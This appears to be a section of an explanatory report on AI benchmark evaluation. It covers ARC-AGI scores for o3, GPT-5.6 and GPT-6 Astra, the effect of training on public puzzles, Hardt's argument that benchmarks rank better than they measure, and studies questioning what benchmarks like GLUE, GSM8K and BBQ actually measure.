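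The 68-point gap between NVARC and GPT-5.6 is too large to be due to chance, so we can safely say that a commercial model in July 2026 solved far more of these puzzles than the best contest entry had eight months earlier. But GPT-5.6 could not have run under the contest's rules, so the gap doesn't show that it would have won.

Poetiq's figure for Claude suggests that its harness works with more than one model, but neither that figure nor the 17% that Cognizant reported for its small model should be ranked with verified scores.

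### Four scores for o3

OpenAI's o3 has scores of 87.5%, 75.7%, 53% and 41% on the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and all four are genuine.

The two higher scores belong to a preview version that OpenAI presented with ARC Prize in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview reached 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize now estimates that these runs cost about $27 and $4,560 per task. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version of the benchmark, gave estimates of $200 and $20,000.

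ARC Prize changed its cost estimates without running a new test. The preview had no price, so ARC Prize first used the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and later that of o3-pro. At $200 per task, the cheaper run would have cost $20,000 for the 100 tasks, twice the limit of the public leaderboard on which it took first place.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. This broke no rule, but ARC Prize had not tested a version trained without these puzzles, so it couldn't say how much they had raised the score.

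In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to customers, and ARC Prize measured its score at 41% with low reasoning effort and 53% with medium. The drop from the earlier version's 75.7% to 53% is too large to be luck, but it does not show how much training on ARC puzzles had helped, because the released model differed in other ways too. Besides having no direct training on ARC, it could process images, had less computing for each question and had extra tuning for chat. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which of these changes lowered the score. OpenAI could find out how much the ARC training mattered by training two otherwise identical models, one with the puzzles and one without.

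ARC Prize also tried the released model at high effort, but it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, which would seem to match the preview's level, but the score is about 30% if the missing answers count as wrong. The model tended to finish easy tasks first, and weaker settings had also done poorly on many of the tasks it never finished. The 82% therefore greatly overestimates accuracy on the whole set, and the usual standard error would not show this. ARC Prize disclosed the partial results but kept them off its leaderboard.

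### Rankings and absolute scores

Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks are much better at ranking models than at measuring how good they are. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test, accuracy fell but the order of the models barely changed. *ImageNot* (2024) used a dataset of noisy web material that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. The main ImageNet-era designs, trained from scratch on this dataset, ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

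A simple model shows why this can happen. Let a model's score be its ability *a*, plus the points *p* it gained by preparing for this test, minus the test's difficulty *d*. For models 1 and 2,

score₁ − score₂ = (*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (*p*₁ − *p*₂).

When two models are scored on the same test, its difficulty doesn't affect which ranks higher, because a harder test lowers both scores. Preparation can affect the ranking unless both models had the same amount. Preparation was roughly equal for ImageNet, where everyone trained on the same photographs, but language-model developers choose their own training data.

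Suppose model 1 has an ability of 70 and gained 2 points from preparation, while model 2 has an ability of 66 and gained 10. On a test with a difficulty of 10, model 2 scores 66 and model 1 scores 62. Model 1 would score higher on a test that neither developer prepared for. Hardt compares model 2 to a weaker student who crammed for the exam. His remedy, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed, is to train every model on the same task data before testing it.

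*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this remedy that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate training data. Models' rankings on GSM8K differed considerably from their rankings on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems, but the two agreed much better after all the models had received the same preparation. Rankings on GSM8K and a close variant of it agreed both before and after the preparation.

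Agreement between two tests doesn't prove that a ranking is right, since a developer may have prepared equally well for both. The remedy also requires further training of each model, which an outsider can't do without the owner's permission.

Some decisions need an absolute score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* contrasts a developer who wants to know whether a model is improving with an outside decision-maker who wants to know whether it is safe to allow. A ranking can be enough for the developer, but not for the decision-maker, because even the best model on the list may not be good enough. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* repeats the researcher Kiri Wagstaff's example that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a wild mushroom would want at least 99%.

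### What the test measures

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" takes its title from a Sesame Street book about a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Deborah Raji and her co-authors argue that benchmarks of "general" ability are put together in much the same way.

Their main language example is GLUE, a set of English tests that its creators presented as a measure of general language understanding. The creators collected about 30 task proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then dropped those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. That left eight or nine tasks. Nobody had worked out which skills make up language understanding and checked that the tasks covered them. Yet when a Microsoft model beat the human score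 on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called it a milestone toward general AI.

Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure a general ability, because every dataset is limited and reflects its makers' choices. A small sample can describe a much larger population only if that population is known, as when a pollster learns about millions of voters from a thousand. Nobody has defined such a population for "language understanding", so nobody can draw a fair sample of it. This is a serious objection to Microsoft's claim but a much weaker one to Hardt's. ImageNet's many dog breeds make it an odd summary of the visual world, but it still helped researchers find designs that worked well on other images.

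Bean and colleagues checked how common such problems are. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences by keyword and found 2,189 candidates. A language model reduced these to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered a list of questions about each. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About one in eight took its items only from easily available data, and 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measured something similar.

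These percentages are approximate. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect (a kappa of 0.524). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems. But its creators also presented it as a way to probe informal reasoning, and the problems require reading comprehension. A wrong answer could come from misreading the question, so a score is better evidence of skill at word problems than of skill at logic.

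In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to test whether labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" describe different abilities. If they do, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, but often they didn't. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

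They also found that BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, may be mislabeled. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The passage doesn't say, so the correct answer is that it can't be determined. A biased model might pick John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. A developer who reports higher BBQ accuracy as evidence of less bias may only have built a model that reads more carefully.

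Model size can explain the result for reasoning and knowledge. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models are better at most things. Similarly, vocabulary and running speed would be correlated among children aged 6 to 16 because both improve with age, even though they are different abilities. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor. Their results still show that a high rank on a reasoning benchmark is poor evidence of a special strength in reasoning.

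### What an unclaimed prize shows

An unclaimed prize doesn't prove that AI can't do the task, because the winner also has to meet the contest's rules on hardware, internet access and publication.

In December 2024, the o3 preview scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, but the prize for reaching 85% remained unclaimed. The model was closed, and the run cost $456,000 at later prices. The standings also understated how close contestants were to 85%. The best single score in that year's contest was 55.5%, but ARC Prize found that a large combination of low-cost Kaggle entries could reach 81% on the private tasks.

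In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that reaching the target accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 had become mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so cheaply still required new scientific ideas. Six months later GPT-5.6 passed the 85% target, which fits the first claim. An unclaimed ARC-AGI-2 prize is therefore evidence about cheap, open systems. It would be better evidence about AI in general if many capable teams had tried and no closed system had passed 85% either.

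### What a saturated benchmark shows

A near-perfect score does not show that AI has fully acquired the ability named in the benchmark's title. All three versions of ARC-AGI are supposed to test how well a system handles something new. GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on the first two and below 8% on the third, although the harness accounts for some of that low score. Saturating one version showed that a model could solve puzzles of that kind and difficulty, but gave little indication of how it would do on the next.

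Hiding the test tasks doesn't fully prevent overfitting. Chollet and colleagues believe that models now overfit to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without having seen the hidden tasks, because those tasks are so similar to the public ones. They can't tell whether developers did this deliberately or how many points the overfitting adds to scores.

A system can also pass an item for the wrong reason. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character. ARC Prize found that this theory was wrong but that the level could be passed with it anyway. The second level required the real rule, and the model never recovered. Such luck is much less likely to explain GPT-6 Astra's results, because it would have to recur across many levels of many games.

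Low scores need the same caution. GPT-5.5's score of under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 was sound evidence about that model in ARC Prize's harness, but weak evidence about what its successors could do. Within months, Astra showed that language models can learn unfamiliar games.

### From ARC scores to general intelligence

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3. Astra's 99.9% score with OpenAI's own memory features supports this claim, but its 62.7% score with the Standard harness doesn't. Neither score shows that Astra has artificial general intelligence (AGI), and ARC Prize explicitly declined to say that it does.

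In 2024, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-1 "not an acid test for AGI" and pointed out that the o3 preview still failed some very easy puzzles. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so its caution about Astra restated a position it held before the result. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, but most skills people learn have neither.

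How a model compares with people depends on which human baseline is used. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2, but this figure describes a group, because different people could solve different tasks. The Decoder puts the average test-taker at 60%. GPT-5.6's score of 92.5% is far above that average but below the group's 100%.

Failure on an ARC benchmark is more informative than success. If a system can't learn a game that ordinary people pick up in minutes, it doesn't meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, provided that the harness gave it a fair chance. But a system that learns all the games has passed only one of many possible tests. Chollet's criterion is that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. No single score can show that this criterion has been met, and the outcome depends on how hard and inventively people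 look for such tasks. ARC Prize is still looking for them, and is considering how to test open-ended innovation and self-improvement.
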